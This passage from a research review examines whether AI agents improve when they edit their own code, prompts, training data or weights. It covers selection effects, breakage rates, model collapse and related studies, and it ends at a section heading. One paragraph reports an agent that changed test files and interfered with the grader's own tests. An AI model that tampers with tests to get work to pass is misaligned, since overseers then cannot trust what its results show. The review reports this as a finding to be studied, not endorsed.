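| Run | Share of attempts kept | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 49% | Runs and can edit code |
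| Same, original agent makes every edit | 33% | Runs and can edit code |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 75% | Runs and can edit code |
| Same, original agent makes every edit | 23% | Runs and can edit code |
| AIDE², main run | 7% | Beats the best agent so far on hidden data |

The acceptance rate was 7%, but some of the other 93% of changes may have been harmless or even helpful. The grade of the best agent so far is probably partly luck, so a slightly better child can still score below it. If all 100 agents were equally good and their grades differed only by chance, the highest grade so far would still be beaten about four times on average (½ + ⅓ + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2). The three runs averaged 4.3 accepted changes, so the number of acceptances alone is not evidence of progress.

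Other results indicate that the progress was real. Five of the seven acceptances came in the last three quarters of the main run, where chance alone would produce about 1.4. More importantly, the final agent did better than the first on four benchmarks that were not used for selection. On programming-contest problems, for example, the first agent scored 1,536 and the final agent scored 1,790, while an agent that people had developed over two years scored 1,511.

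The rejected proposals were mostly sensible ideas. Srikanth and colleagues list examples from all three runs, and many resemble well-known methods from search and machine learning research. Having a language model compare solutions in pairs lowered the grade by 0.090 relative to the best agent at the time, and a rule for when to restart lowered it by 0.078. Each of these losses is larger than the gain from the entire main run. Several other proposals lowered the grade by less than 0.01, which is within the noise. The list is only a selection, so we can't use it to estimate the average effect of a proposal.

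About a quarter of the rejected changes that received a grade had beaten the best agent on the scores the agents could see, so a system that relied on those scores would have accepted them. Some accepted changes also contained useless parts. For example, the final agent has a rule meant to avoid choosing a solution with a lucky score, but when the developers replayed the rule on the benchmark runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

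Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether an improved agent is also a better editor. They had the best agent from the first half of the run propose further changes to its own code, and had the human-developed agent propose changes to the same code. Over three runs each, the average grade was 0.780 with the improved agent as editor and 0.782 with the human-developed agent. With so few runs, the test could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

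### Whether newer models change the picture

Newer models help these systems reach higher scores. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports 78.3% on the 60-task version of SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from April 2026. But this score also comes after selection, and much of it may be due to a better underlying model.

The results from AIDE² suggest that selection still matters a great deal with newer models. Most of Claude Opus 4.7's proposals failed to beat the best existing agent, and some were much worse. This is partly because the best agent becomes harder to beat as it improves. A proposal that would have helped the first agent may not help the seventh if the seventh already solves the same problem in another way.

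Live-SWE-agent's results are more favourable. It creates new tools while working on a task, and the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 70.6% to 75.4%. Because the agent makes these tools during the task, they can't be screened on a benchmark first. The agent can still try a tool and abandon it if it fails, so internal selection may account for some of the gain. A tool made for one task also carries less risk than a permanent change, because a bad one doesn't affect the next task.

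## Does seeing its failures help a system make better changes?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits showed no sign of targeting the failures that prompted them, but the agent that wrote the code never saw those failures. In two controlled experiments, the editor therefore sees the failed question, the answer given and the correct answer.

### Small models that rewrite their own instructions

The first experiment used Qwen3-4B, a language model small enough to run on a laptop. It answered 180 reasoning questions under three lines of instructions, which told it to think briefly, finish with a line that starts with "Answer:", and give option letters for multiple-choice questions. The model then received one of its failures, drawn at random, wrote a short diagnosis, and rewrote the instructions. Every working rewrite was scored on all 180 questions, with no selection.

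He repeated this with three faulty rules added to the instructions. One was to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, which cut the model's accuracy on arithmetic from 80% to 27%. Another was to write counts in words, which the scoring program marked as wrong, so accuracy on counting fell from 90% to zero. The model did not follow the third rule.

| | Original instructions | With faulty rules |
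|---|---|---|
| Score before the rewrite | 79.4% | 53.3% |
| Repair rate of the failure shown | 52% | 61% |
| Repair rate of other failures | 27% | 24% |
| Average change in score | −19.0 points | +5.4 points |
| Rewrites that beat the parent | 4 of 27 | 21 of 28 |

In both cases, the model repaired the failure it had seen about twice as often as the others, or more, so its edits were directed. But the average rewrite of the original instructions repaired about 10 of the 37 failures and broke about 44 of the 143 correct answers, a net loss of about 34 answers out of 180, or 19 percentage points. With the faulty rules, the average rewrite repaired about 21 of 84 failures and broke about 11 of 96 correct answers.

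The model made better changes when it saw a failure than when it saw nothing. Without any evidence, rewriting the original instructions lowered the score by an average of 35 points, and rewriting the faulty ones lowered it by 12. These averages come from only three and four rewrites, respectively, but the differences are large. Even with feedback, rewriting the original instructions gave much worse results than leaving them unchanged.

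Of the broken answers, 58% failed on form because the new response hit the length limit, used the wrong format or had no final answer line. One line in the original instructions limited the reasoning to 150 words and set the answer format. Rewrites that kept this line word for word lost 4.9 points on average, while those that changed it lost 26. When the instructions contained faulty rules, the model usually edited the rule it suspected and left the length and format line alone. The model determined which rewrites kept the line, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too. Allowing longer responses and accepting other formats reduced the average loss to 9.8 points, so form explains only part of the loss.

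The model's diagnoses were sometimes badly wrong. In 12 cases, it was shown a failure caused by the rule about counts, such as answering "five" when the correct answer was "5". In six of these cases, it diagnosed a failure to follow the rule. None of the 12 rewrites removed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly. Even with explicit permission to change rules about how answers are written, the model fixed this one in only 1 of 11 attempts. It did better with the rounding rule, which it identified as misapplied in five of six cases and then fixed each time.

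### Repairs against breakages

He explains these results with a formula for the expected net score change:

Δ = [F(r + (1 − r)sπ) − b(N − F)] / N

The agent fails F of N questions, and the edit removes one cause of failure. A share π of the failures have that cause, and removing it repairs each of those failures with probability s. The edit also repairs each failure with probability r for unrelated reasons, and breaks each correct answer with probability b. The first part of the formula gives the number of repairs, and the second the number of breakages.

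Suppose an agent fails 37 of 180 questions, and an edit breaks 5% of its correct answers, or about seven. If the edit fixes only the failure that the editor saw, the agent loses about six correct answers overall, or 3.4 percentage points. If the same cause produced half of the failures and the edit fixes all of those, the agent gains about 11 correct answers overall, or 6.3 percentage points.

As the agent improves, it gets harder for an edit to repair as many answers as it breaks, because there are fewer failures to repair and more correct answers to lose. When the agent scores 79%, an edit that breaks 5% of the correct answers has to repair 19% of the failures to keep the score from falling. When the agent scores 95%, the same edit has to repair 95% of them.

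This explains some of the contrast in the first experiment. If the rewrites of the original instructions had broken only 11% of correct answers, the rate with the faulty rules, they would still have lost about 3 points. The formula is a simplification because a real edit can remove several causes or none, and He did not fit it to the data.

### Seeing the failure itself or a different one

In the second experiment, He prevented the editor from changing the answer format and divided the instructions into seven sections, one general and the others for particular types of question. For each target failure, the model wrote separate edits after seeing the target, after seeing a different failure of the same type, and after seeing a failure of another type. A held-out test of 240 questions measured the edits' effect on the score.

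Qwen3-4B repaired the target failure 20 percentage points more often when it saw that failure than when it saw a similar one (95% interval 9 to 32). For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the difference was 7 points and was not statistically significant.

With the answer format protected, Qwen3-4B's edits broke only 5 to 7% of correct answers. Its edits to the original instructions lowered the held-out score by 0.2 to 1.0 points on average. This fits the idea that the format line caused much of the earlier damage, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

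He ran the same comparison on an agent that answers questions about an online shop by writing short Python programs. The programs call a library of helper functions, which the editor can change. In one version, He planted three bugs in the helpers, such as reading only the first page of a customer's orders. The version without planted bugs also had systematic problems, passing dates in the wrong format and comparing prices in dollars with prices in cents.

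The table gives the average change in the held-out score, in points, over versions with and without planted faults. In each pair, the first figure is for edits that could rewrite everything, and the second is for edits restricted to one part, which He chose using knowledge of the target.

| Failure the editor saw | Qwen3-4B instructions | Phi-4-mini instructions | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|
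| The target | +1.3 / +1.8 | +2.1 / −0.4 | +4.4 / +11.2 |
| Another of the same type | +1.4 / +1.6 | +1.2 / +0.6 | +4.9 / +11.1 |
| One of a different type | +1.0 / +1.9 | +2.2 / +2.1 | +5.1 / +6.6 |

For Qwen3-4B, seeing the target failure made it more likely to be fixed but barely affected the held-out score. For the tool-using agent, seeing a similar failure was as useful as seeing the target, because failures of the same type had the same cause. Seeing a failure of a different type was clearly less useful when the editor could change only one part.

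These comparisons involved no selection, so the positive averages for the tool-using agent are evidence of a bias toward improvement. Even without planted bugs, one-part edits gained 9.8 points when the editor saw the target. However, the editor had been told which part to change. When it could rewrite everything, about half of its rewrites were exact copies of the agent.

Limiting edits to the right section can matter more than showing the model the right failure. When Qwen3-4B could change only the arithmetic section, it fixed 65% of the errors that the rounding rule had caused on held-out questions, even though the failure it had seen was unrelated. It fixed 8% when it rewrote all the instructions after the same feedback.

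He also ran loops of eight edits, keeping an edit only if the score on a separate set of questions did not fall. One loop rewrote all the instructions each time, and another changed one section. He compared them with GEPA, a method that Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, in which a model reflects on a few attempts at a time and proposes new prompts for testing. With a faulty rounding rule in the instructions, the three methods gained 14.5, 13.3 and 14.4 points, each by removing the rule. With the original instructions, the two loops gained 0.4 and 0.6 points, and GEPA lost 0.3. The choice of method made little difference, at least for this model and budget. Gains were much larger when the instructions contained an obvious fault, but the two versions also had different starting scores, so the fault may not be the whole explanation.

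### Feedback with the wrong answers

If a model learns from its errors, giving it wrong answers should make its changes worse. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on methods that use a model's written criticism the way ordinary training uses a gradient.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet started with a minimal prompt, such as an instruction to answer the multiple-choice question, and revised it for ten rounds. The three question sets covered graduate-level science, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operations. In some runs, every new prompt replaced the old one. In others, the model wrote three candidates per round, and the best replaced the current prompt only if it scored higher on a validation set.

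Deliberately wrong answers did not significantly reduce the final score on any of the three question sets, with or without selection, but the tests could have missed a modest effect. Melcer and colleagues had 30 runs per configuration without selection, which gave each comparison a 79% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. With selection they had only five, and the chance was 12%. Each question set had two comparisons without selection and two with it, so the chance that at least one of the four would detect a difference of that size was 96%.

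The model could also improve a prompt without seeing any questions. When Melcer and colleagues asked it to rewrite the prompt to improve the quality and accuracy of the output, scores rose on the science and arithmetic questions, even when every rewrite replaced its parent. Asking it only to rephrase the prompt did not significantly improve scores. On the logic puzzles, the unselected "improve" rewrites probably lowered the score (the test for an improvement gave p = 0.9995).

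Melcer and colleagues think the rewrites mostly add generic advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to fit the length limit. They rarely found lessons from a particular question. When they extended the process to 100 rounds, accuracy on the training questions was about the same after ten passes through them as after one. When the process used wrong answers, the prompts never learned to reproduce them.

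This is good evidence of a bias toward improvement, though a shallow one. On two of the three sets, unselected rewrites helped on average by adding advice that most bare prompts lack, but that advice helps only the first time it is added. He's original instructions already covered step-by-step thinking and answer format, which may be why rewriting them didn't help.

Prompts written with feedback still did better than "improve" prompts on the logic puzzles and arithmetic. On the logic puzzles, removing the answers from the feedback hurt performance, but replacing them with wrong answers did not. Perhaps the model learns from the form of an answer, or from the fact that its attempts often fail, even when the feedback's details are wrong.

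In one run, an error in the feedback even helped. The most useful part of the best prompt for the logic puzzles was an instruction never to accept "unknown" as an answer. It came from a model acting as critic, which had wrongly claimed that one of the undecidable puzzles had a complete solution. The instruction was wrong for such puzzles, but it raised the score because the model solving the puzzles tended to give up too early.

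Selection had little detectable effect in the main experiment. In a follow-up on the logic puzzles with a model as critic, choosing among five candidates per round worked better than accepting every rewrite, but testing a single candidate and rejecting it if it did not improve the score had no significant benefit. Selection seems to have helped here mainly by giving the model more chances to find a good prompt, and less by blocking harmful ones.

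### Learning from failures over several rounds

*STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports less stable results from using stronger models to rewrite prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and fairly weak model. In one example, feedback on a failed question raised accuracy from 74.1% to 88.9%, while feedback on a correctly answered question lowered it to 38.5%. One possible explanation is that a critic asked to find fault with a good answer invents a problem.

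Repeated feedback on failures eventually did harm as well. Without a check for newly broken answers, accuracy peaked at 88.9%, then fell to 73.2% after 12 rounds, slightly below its starting point. By then the prompt was over 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A similar prompt for general yes-or-no questions included a definition of "project" that covered TV shows, specials and spinoffs, presumably because of one earlier question.

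STEVE, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, learns only from failures and rejects a new prompt if it breaks too many answers that used to be right. They compared it with versions that lacked one of these features:

| Version | School mathematics | Common sense | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 76.3% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Feedback only on correct answers | 76.5% | 86.8% | 76.1% |
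| Feedback on failures, no check for breakages | 84.1% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| Full method | 86.2% | 93.2% | 95.7% |

Failures were clearly the better source of feedback. But the best prompt from each run was chosen using validation questions, so these scores were measured after selection and can hide a decline late in the run.

In a newer test, GPT-5.4 edited the prompts and GPT-5.4-mini followed them. The full method raised accuracy from 18% to 52% on a hard counting task, but only from 98.0% to 98.3% on school mathematics, where the starting prompt left few failures to fix.

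A gain on the questions used for selection may also not carry over to other questions. In one experiment in *SPLICE* (2026), a search for better prompts gained 5.9 points on the selection questions but only 0.1 on held-out ones. Other searches produce gains that do carry over. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports held-out improvements in all three runs, averaging 0.107 on the agent's reward score. The improvement did not come from memorization. The best prompt contained answers to some training questions, but it gained only 0.090 on those questions.

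### Evidence from larger models

Nobody seems to have used a large model to repeat He's randomized comparison. The closest evidence comes from systems that require the editor to name the tasks it expects each edit to fix.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, had GPT-5.4 edit the scaffold of a coding agent that also ran on GPT-5.4. Over ten rounds, the best score on 89 command-line tasks rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. About 34% of the repairs the editor predicted occurred, compared with 6.5% for random predictions, and it predicted about half of the repairs that occurred. But only 12% of the breakages it predicted occurred, compared with 5.6% for random predictions, and it predicted only 11% of the breakages that occurred.

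The editor's advantage is smaller than these figures suggest, because the random predictions appear to cover all 89 tasks, most of which the agent already solved. Random guesses among only the failing tasks might be right about a quarter of the time. Still, the editor was much better at predicting what its edits would fix than what they would break, and the formula shows why that difference matters.

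Lin and colleagues also added the final version's components to the original agent one at a time. The new memory, tools and automatic checks each raised the score by 2.2 to 5.6 points, while the new instructions lowered it by 2.3. That loss amounts to only about two tasks, but it fits the other evidence that instructions are easy to make worse.

Predictions were less accurate in *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026). A Qwen model with 176 billion parameters (6 billion active at a time) edited the scaffold of a smaller Qwen model that fixes software bugs. Only one in ten of the tasks the editor expected to repair passed in the next round. Across 18 runs, its edits repaired 148 validation tasks and broke 134, counting only changes that also appeared in a repeat test. With six rounds per run and 50 validation tasks, that is a net gain of about a quarter of a percentage point per round. Each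 round began with three candidates, so selection may have contributed to this small gain.

Reading a record of a failure is often not enough to find its cause. When Wang and colleagues inserted a faulty step into an agent's work, a model that read the record named that step or a neighbouring one only 57% of the time. They also let the editor revise its own tools and notes between rounds. In the one run where the editor could not test its edits before submitting them, no later scaffold beat the original on the validation tasks. In another run, the editor could test a draft on a training task first, and the final scaffold solved 41% of held-out tasks, compared with 34% for the original.

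An edit can still succeed when most of the repairs predicted for it do not happen. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes an agent that wrote correct fixes but also changed the test files, which interfered with the grader's own tests. After an edit that addressed this behavior, only one of five predicted repairs occurred, yet the score rose from 10.0 to 62.5. The editor had found a shared cause of many failures but could not predict which tasks would benefit.

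## What happens when every change is kept?

Most of the experiments so far tested edits one at a time or kept only the better ones. A system without external selection would build each edit on the last, so a mistake in round 2 would remain in round 10 unless a later edit fixed it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run without an archive was one such chain of edits, and its scores hardly changed. Other experiments have followed many more chains, some much longer.

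### Drift toward familiar programs

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky asked a language model to change a small program 300 times, each time starting from the previous result. The programs steer a simulated agent around a grid, with rules such as turning left if there is a wall ahead. At each step, the model saw only the current program and the vocabulary of the programming language. A checker sent back anything that was not a valid program, and the experimenters accepted every valid change.

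They counted distinct programs and distinct *skeletons*. A skeleton is a program's arrangement of conditions, loops and steps, without details such as which way to turn. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left" and "if there is a hazard on the right, move forward" have the same skeleton.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, produced 150 chains from 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs. The median chain visited about 10 skeletons, and 87% of chains visited fewer than 20. Random mutation, which replaced a random part of the program with random code, visited about 143 skeletons and 270 distinct programs per chain. The language therefore allowed much more variety than the model produced. Most of the model's chains produced little new after the first 50 to 100 steps.

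Many of the repeats came from short cycles. Often the model changed program A into program B, then changed B back into A. One chain alternated between two programs for most of its 300 steps. This is likely because the model had no record of earlier versions. If the most natural small change to A produces B, the most natural small change to B may well be to undo it.

The wording of the request made a large difference. The table shows averages over 30 chains for each of four wordings.

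| What the request asked for | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| a program "slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

A model that keeps the skeleton when asked for a small mutation is arguably just following instructions. But this is only part of the explanation, because Gurkan and colleagues also found that wordings with nearly the same meaning could lead to very different amounts of variety.

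The choice of model also affected variety. In one chain, Claude Sonnet 4 produced only six different programs, all with the same skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced up to 301 different programs, the count for a chain with no repeats, and up to 225 skeletons. Reasoning increased variety in both models tested with and without it. The ranking of models is uncertain, however, because the experimenters ran each of the seven only once per wording.

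These experiments measured the structure of programs, not their performance. The observed bias is toward familiar structures, which may be better or worse than the structure of the starting program. Swapping left for right can also ruin an agent without changing its structure. A chain that keeps returning to the same few programs can't keep improving or keep getting worse.

### Asking repeatedly for better code

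A program's speed is easy to measure, and it can rise a great deal without selection. In the blog post *write better code* (2025), a programmer asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a program that searches a million random numbers for the smallest and largest whose digits add up to 30, then replied "write better code" four times. The four revisions ran 2.7, 5.1, 4.1 and about 100 times as fast as the first version. The programmer did help once, by fixing the second revision by hand after it crashed. By the end, the program also had features that nobody had asked for, such as performance logging and a formatted table of results.

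In a second chain, the programmer explicitly asked for optimized code, and the first version ran 59 times as fast as the original. The next two ran 9 and 65 times as fast, but they computed the digit sums wrongly because they added each number's hexadecimal (base-16) digits, which gives 16 a digit sum of 1 instead of 7. Selecting on speed alone would have picked the last of these three versions.

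Code often becomes less secure when every change is kept. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025), GPT-4o revised ten security-critical programs for ten rounds under four kinds of request. Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities at first, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities, requests for speed to 124, vague requests for improvement to 67, and requests for better security to 38. In one program, the first round of speed improvements removed a check on memory limits, and by round 7 the program had several errors in which it used memory it had already released.

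The starting programs had no known vulnerabilities, so at first the count could only rise. That makes the experiment a good test of whether edits introduce flaws but a poor test of whether they remove them. Of the rounds that asked for better security, 27% improved it overall, and most of those were among the first three rounds.

Newer models seem to do less damage. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) found that 43.7% of GPT-4o's chains had more vulnerabilities after ten rounds than at the start, compared with 10.5% for GPT-5 Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. This comparison exaggerates the progress because the counts for the newer models include only serious vulnerabilities. But the average number of serious vulnerabilities changed little in the newer models' chains (+0.13 for GPT-5 Nano, −0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −0.13 for DeepSeek-V3), so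 they show almost no bias in either direction on that measure.

### How often edits break what already works

The speed and security experiments mix repairs with breakages. In *CodeChat-Eval*, Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2026) isolated the breakages by asking for changes that should leave a program's behaviour the same, such as adding comments or avoiding recursion. Eight models each wrote 542 short programs and then carried out nine such requests per program, without seeing any test results. The average share of correct programs fell from 82% to 54% on one set of tasks and from 75% to 44% on the other. GPT-5 lost 20% of its initial pass rate on one set and 27% on the other, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, lost about two thirds on both.

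GPT-5 broke programs at a fairly steady rate. Judging by how many rounds its programs stayed correct, each request on one set of tasks broke 4 to 5% of the programs that had been correct until then, both early and late in the chain. On the other set, the rate began at about 8% and settled near 5%. A few broken programs became correct again by accident, so on the first set about 75% were correct at the end, although roughly 63% had stayed correct throughout.

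When asked to change a correct program's underlying method, the eight models broke it about 20% of the time on average, more often than with any other type of request. Edits to an agent's scaffold often involve this type of change.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested newer models on longer chains of edits, using 52 kinds of document, from accounting ledgers to music notation. They paired each edit with one that reverses it, so a perfect editor would restore the original every time. For example, a model would split a ledger by type of expense and then merge the parts. The table shows how similar the documents still were to the originals, in percent.

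| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

In a longer run of 100 edits, GPT 5.4's figure fell to 58.7. The loss slowed over time, perhaps because the most fragile documents had already broken. Giving the models tools for reading, writing and running files made the results slightly worse.

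Python code was the main exception. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved it almost perfectly over 20 edits. This is encouraging for agents that edit their own scaffolds, which are often in Python, but less so for agents that edit their own written instructions.

Most of the damage came from rare, large failures. For GPT 5.4, about 81% of the total loss came from pairs of edits that each lowered the score by at least 10 points. Only 14% of its runs had such a failure in the first pair, but 55% had one within ten pairs. A developer who watched a few edits and saw no harm could easily underestimate the risk of a long chain.

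Code can become harder to edit even if it still works. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tracked coding agents through long tasks and found that the average number of functions with many branches rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of this growth presumably happened because the programs had more to do by the end. But if complicated code is easier to break, the rate of breakage could rise over a chain of changes.

### Why early changes can help and later ones harm

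Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, and its editor can fix only 20 of the 40 failures. Each edit repairs half of the remaining fixable failures and breaks 3% of the correct answers. The score after further edits depends on whether those edits can also repair answers broken by earlier ones.

| Expected score after round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later edits never repair breakages | 60 | 68.2 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 69.1 | 59.9 |
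| Later edits repair half of them each round | 60 | 68.2 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |

The first edit repairs ten failures and breaks about two correct answers, for a net gain of about eight. Before the fourth edit, only 2.5 of the original fixable failures remain. If the editor can't repair the answers it broke, the fourth edit gains 1.25 answers and loses about 2.1, and the score falls from then on. If the editor can repair them, the score levels off once each edit breaks as many answers as it repairs.

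A positive average effect in the first round is therefore weak evidence about the effect in the tenth. The prompts in STEVE that improved and then deteriorated fit this pattern, as do the security improvements that came mostly in the first three rounds. The blog post's speed chain fits less well, because its largest gain came in the fourth round. Large improvements can remain available for some time if an editor doesn't find them right away.

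In the first row of the table, an editor that stopped after round 3 would keep almost all of its gain. But without a test, it would have to recognize for itself when to stop, which is a form of internal selection.

### Training on unfiltered output

A related problem arises when models train on their own output. Each round of training changes the model that produces the next round's data, whereas the editor in the chains above stayed the same while the program changed.

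In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that training indiscriminately on model-generated data makes the tails of the original distribution disappear, as *Technohybridism* (2026) summarizes. The tails are the rare cases, such as unusual words or uncommon ways of solving a problem. Researchers call this loss *model collapse*. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) attributes it to three errors that accumulate over rounds of training: each round's sample is finite, the model can't represent the data perfectly, and training doesn't find the best possible fit.

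A finite sample is enough to cause collapse. If a pattern makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 100 items misses it 37% of the time. A model that learns only from that sample won't produce the pattern, so it will also be missing from the next model's training data.

*Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes the basic process as a chain, in which one fits a model to real data, draws new data from the model, fits the next model to those, and repeats. Suppose the model is a bell curve, the real values have an average of 50 and a variance of 100, and each sample contains ten values. The values in a sample lie closer to their own average than to the true one, so the measured variance is on average a tenth too low. Each round repeats this error:

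| Expected variance after | 1 round | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data replace the old | 90 | 35 | 12 | 0.5 |
| New data join the old | 90 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

If new data replace the old, the model ends up producing almost the same value every time. That value is typically about 10 away from the true average of 50, because errors in the average also accumulate. If the real sample and all later ones stay in the training set, the variance never falls below about 84 on average, and the typical error in the average is only about 4. This is because each new sample makes up a smaller share of the data than the one before, so it can distort the model less.

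Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that keeping the real data in this way can also prevent collapse in practice. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), later papers have proved that mixing real and synthetic data reduces collapse for many kinds of model. Much of the remaining debate is about how much real data is enough. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that when fresh data were scarce, errors still accumulated in diffusion models, which are often used to generate images.

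Even replacing all the data need not cause collapse if the sample size grows fast enough. In the bell-curve example, doubling the sample size every round keeps the expected variance above 81. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites a 2026 paper on fitting bell curves titled "Model collapse is avoidable even as real data vanishes".

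Training a code-writing model on its own output can be very harmful. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) had four small models write code, trained each on 5,000 of its own samples, and repeated this for five rounds. They also tried filtering the samples, either by fixed rules, such as whether the code compiles, or by the model's own scores. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts at a set of programming problems, and includes only the better version of each kind of filter.

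| Model | Before | No filter | Fixed rule | Model's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Some of the loss may come from repeatedly training small models on a narrow set of prompts, which could do harm even with good data. The filters helped in most cases but never restored the starting level. The fixed rules were external but weak. For the Qwen model in the last round, requiring code to compile raised the share of training samples that ran from 33% to 90%, but the rules did not check whether a program solved its problem.

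## Do AI systems' changes to weights and training code improve them?

Training models on their own unfiltered code made them much worse. But a model can also write training material about something it has just read, to put the information into a form that is easier to learn. This material contains information from outside the model, so training on it need not lead to model collapse.

### Study notes

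In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built SEAL around this idea. They gave a fairly small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, a passage from SQuAD, a collection of short texts with questions and answers. The model listed statements that follow from the passage. An ordinary training procedure then adjusted the model's weights to fit the passage and these statements, and the updated model answered questions about the passage without seeing it.

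They also trained the model to write better notes, using its later answers as the reward. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly when it studied one passage at a time and when it studied 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's notes, before reward training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
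| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's notes, after reward training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Nobody screened the notes used in the third row, so its gains of 7.0 and 8.3 points over the unchanged model measure the bias toward improvement before reward training. Training on the passage alone made almost no difference, so the gains came from the notes.

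People did select other parts of the process. They decided that the model should list implications, and they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the notes. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-modification could in principle be any code, while SEAL lets the model write only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. This restriction limits the damage a bad proposal can do.

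The scores also don't measure most of the possible harm, because the questions cover only what the model has just studied. When Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse. An update can therefore improve the model's knowledge of the new passage while improving its overall knowledge less, or even reducing it.

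### How reward training changes the proposals

In each of the two rounds of reward training, the model wrote five sets of notes for each of 50 passages. Zweiger and colleagues trained three copies of the model on each set, averaged their scores, and kept the best set for each passage. They then trained the model to produce notes like the 50 sets they had kept. One round required 750 short training runs, which took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors.

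After training, the model no longer needs this filter. Its notes on new passages, again unscreened, raised the score by 14.3 points for one passage and 11.1 for 200. Selection during training had made the model's later changes more biased toward improvement, much as Siper and colleagues' editor learned from the results of earlier edits to trading programs.

The model learned, in part, to write more detailed notes. Asking for longer notes also helped, and reward training added a similar further gain. After reward training, the small model's notes were about as useful as GPT-4.1's for single passages. The 0.7-point difference between them is too small to mean much with 974 questions.

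This training depended on human-written questions and reference answers. Most text doesn't come with these, so Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. The selection would then be internal, and if the model misread the passage, the error could affect both its notes and its questions.

### A model that edits its own weights

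SEAL changes weights through training, which computes how to adjust each one. A model can also write the new values directly, but this is much riskier because random changes to many weights almost always do harm.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, to get better at competition mathematics by editing its own weights. The model worked in a Python session where it could read and replace its weights but couldn't train. It could request 20 runs of itself, each of which could answer practice problems, with or without the current edit, or return the network's *hidden states*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

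The model therefore had a lot of outside information:

- Before it started, it received its graded answers to 256 practice problems, including how many had run out of tokens.
- It had reference answers to the practice problems, and a program graded the edited and unedited versions on the same problems.
- The instructions told it to find the cause of its unfinished answers, to test edits at several strengths, and to submit nothing if no edit helped.
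- It had a ready-made function for weakening one pattern, or "direction", in what a layer writes.

But the model decided which edit to submit, if any. Selection was therefore internal, although it relied on answers that people had supplied.

In one session, answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, and about 80% of the model's answers reached that limit before finishing. Nearly all the finished answers were correct. The model compared its hidden states in finished and unfinished answers and tried to remove the difference in its late layers. Most of these edits made the model worse. In one test, an edit fixed one answer and broke six. The model then moved to layer 8 of 64, weakened the corresponding direction there by 5%, and submitted that edit.

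On 39 practice problems, the submitted edit raised accuracy from 22.4% to 29.6%. On 490 held-out problems, it raised accuracy only from 57.2% to 58.3% (p = 0.038). The model had used the practice problems to choose the edit, so some of the gain on them was probably luck. The held-out test also allowed 16,384 tokens per answer, so finishing sooner helps less.

### What an outside check added

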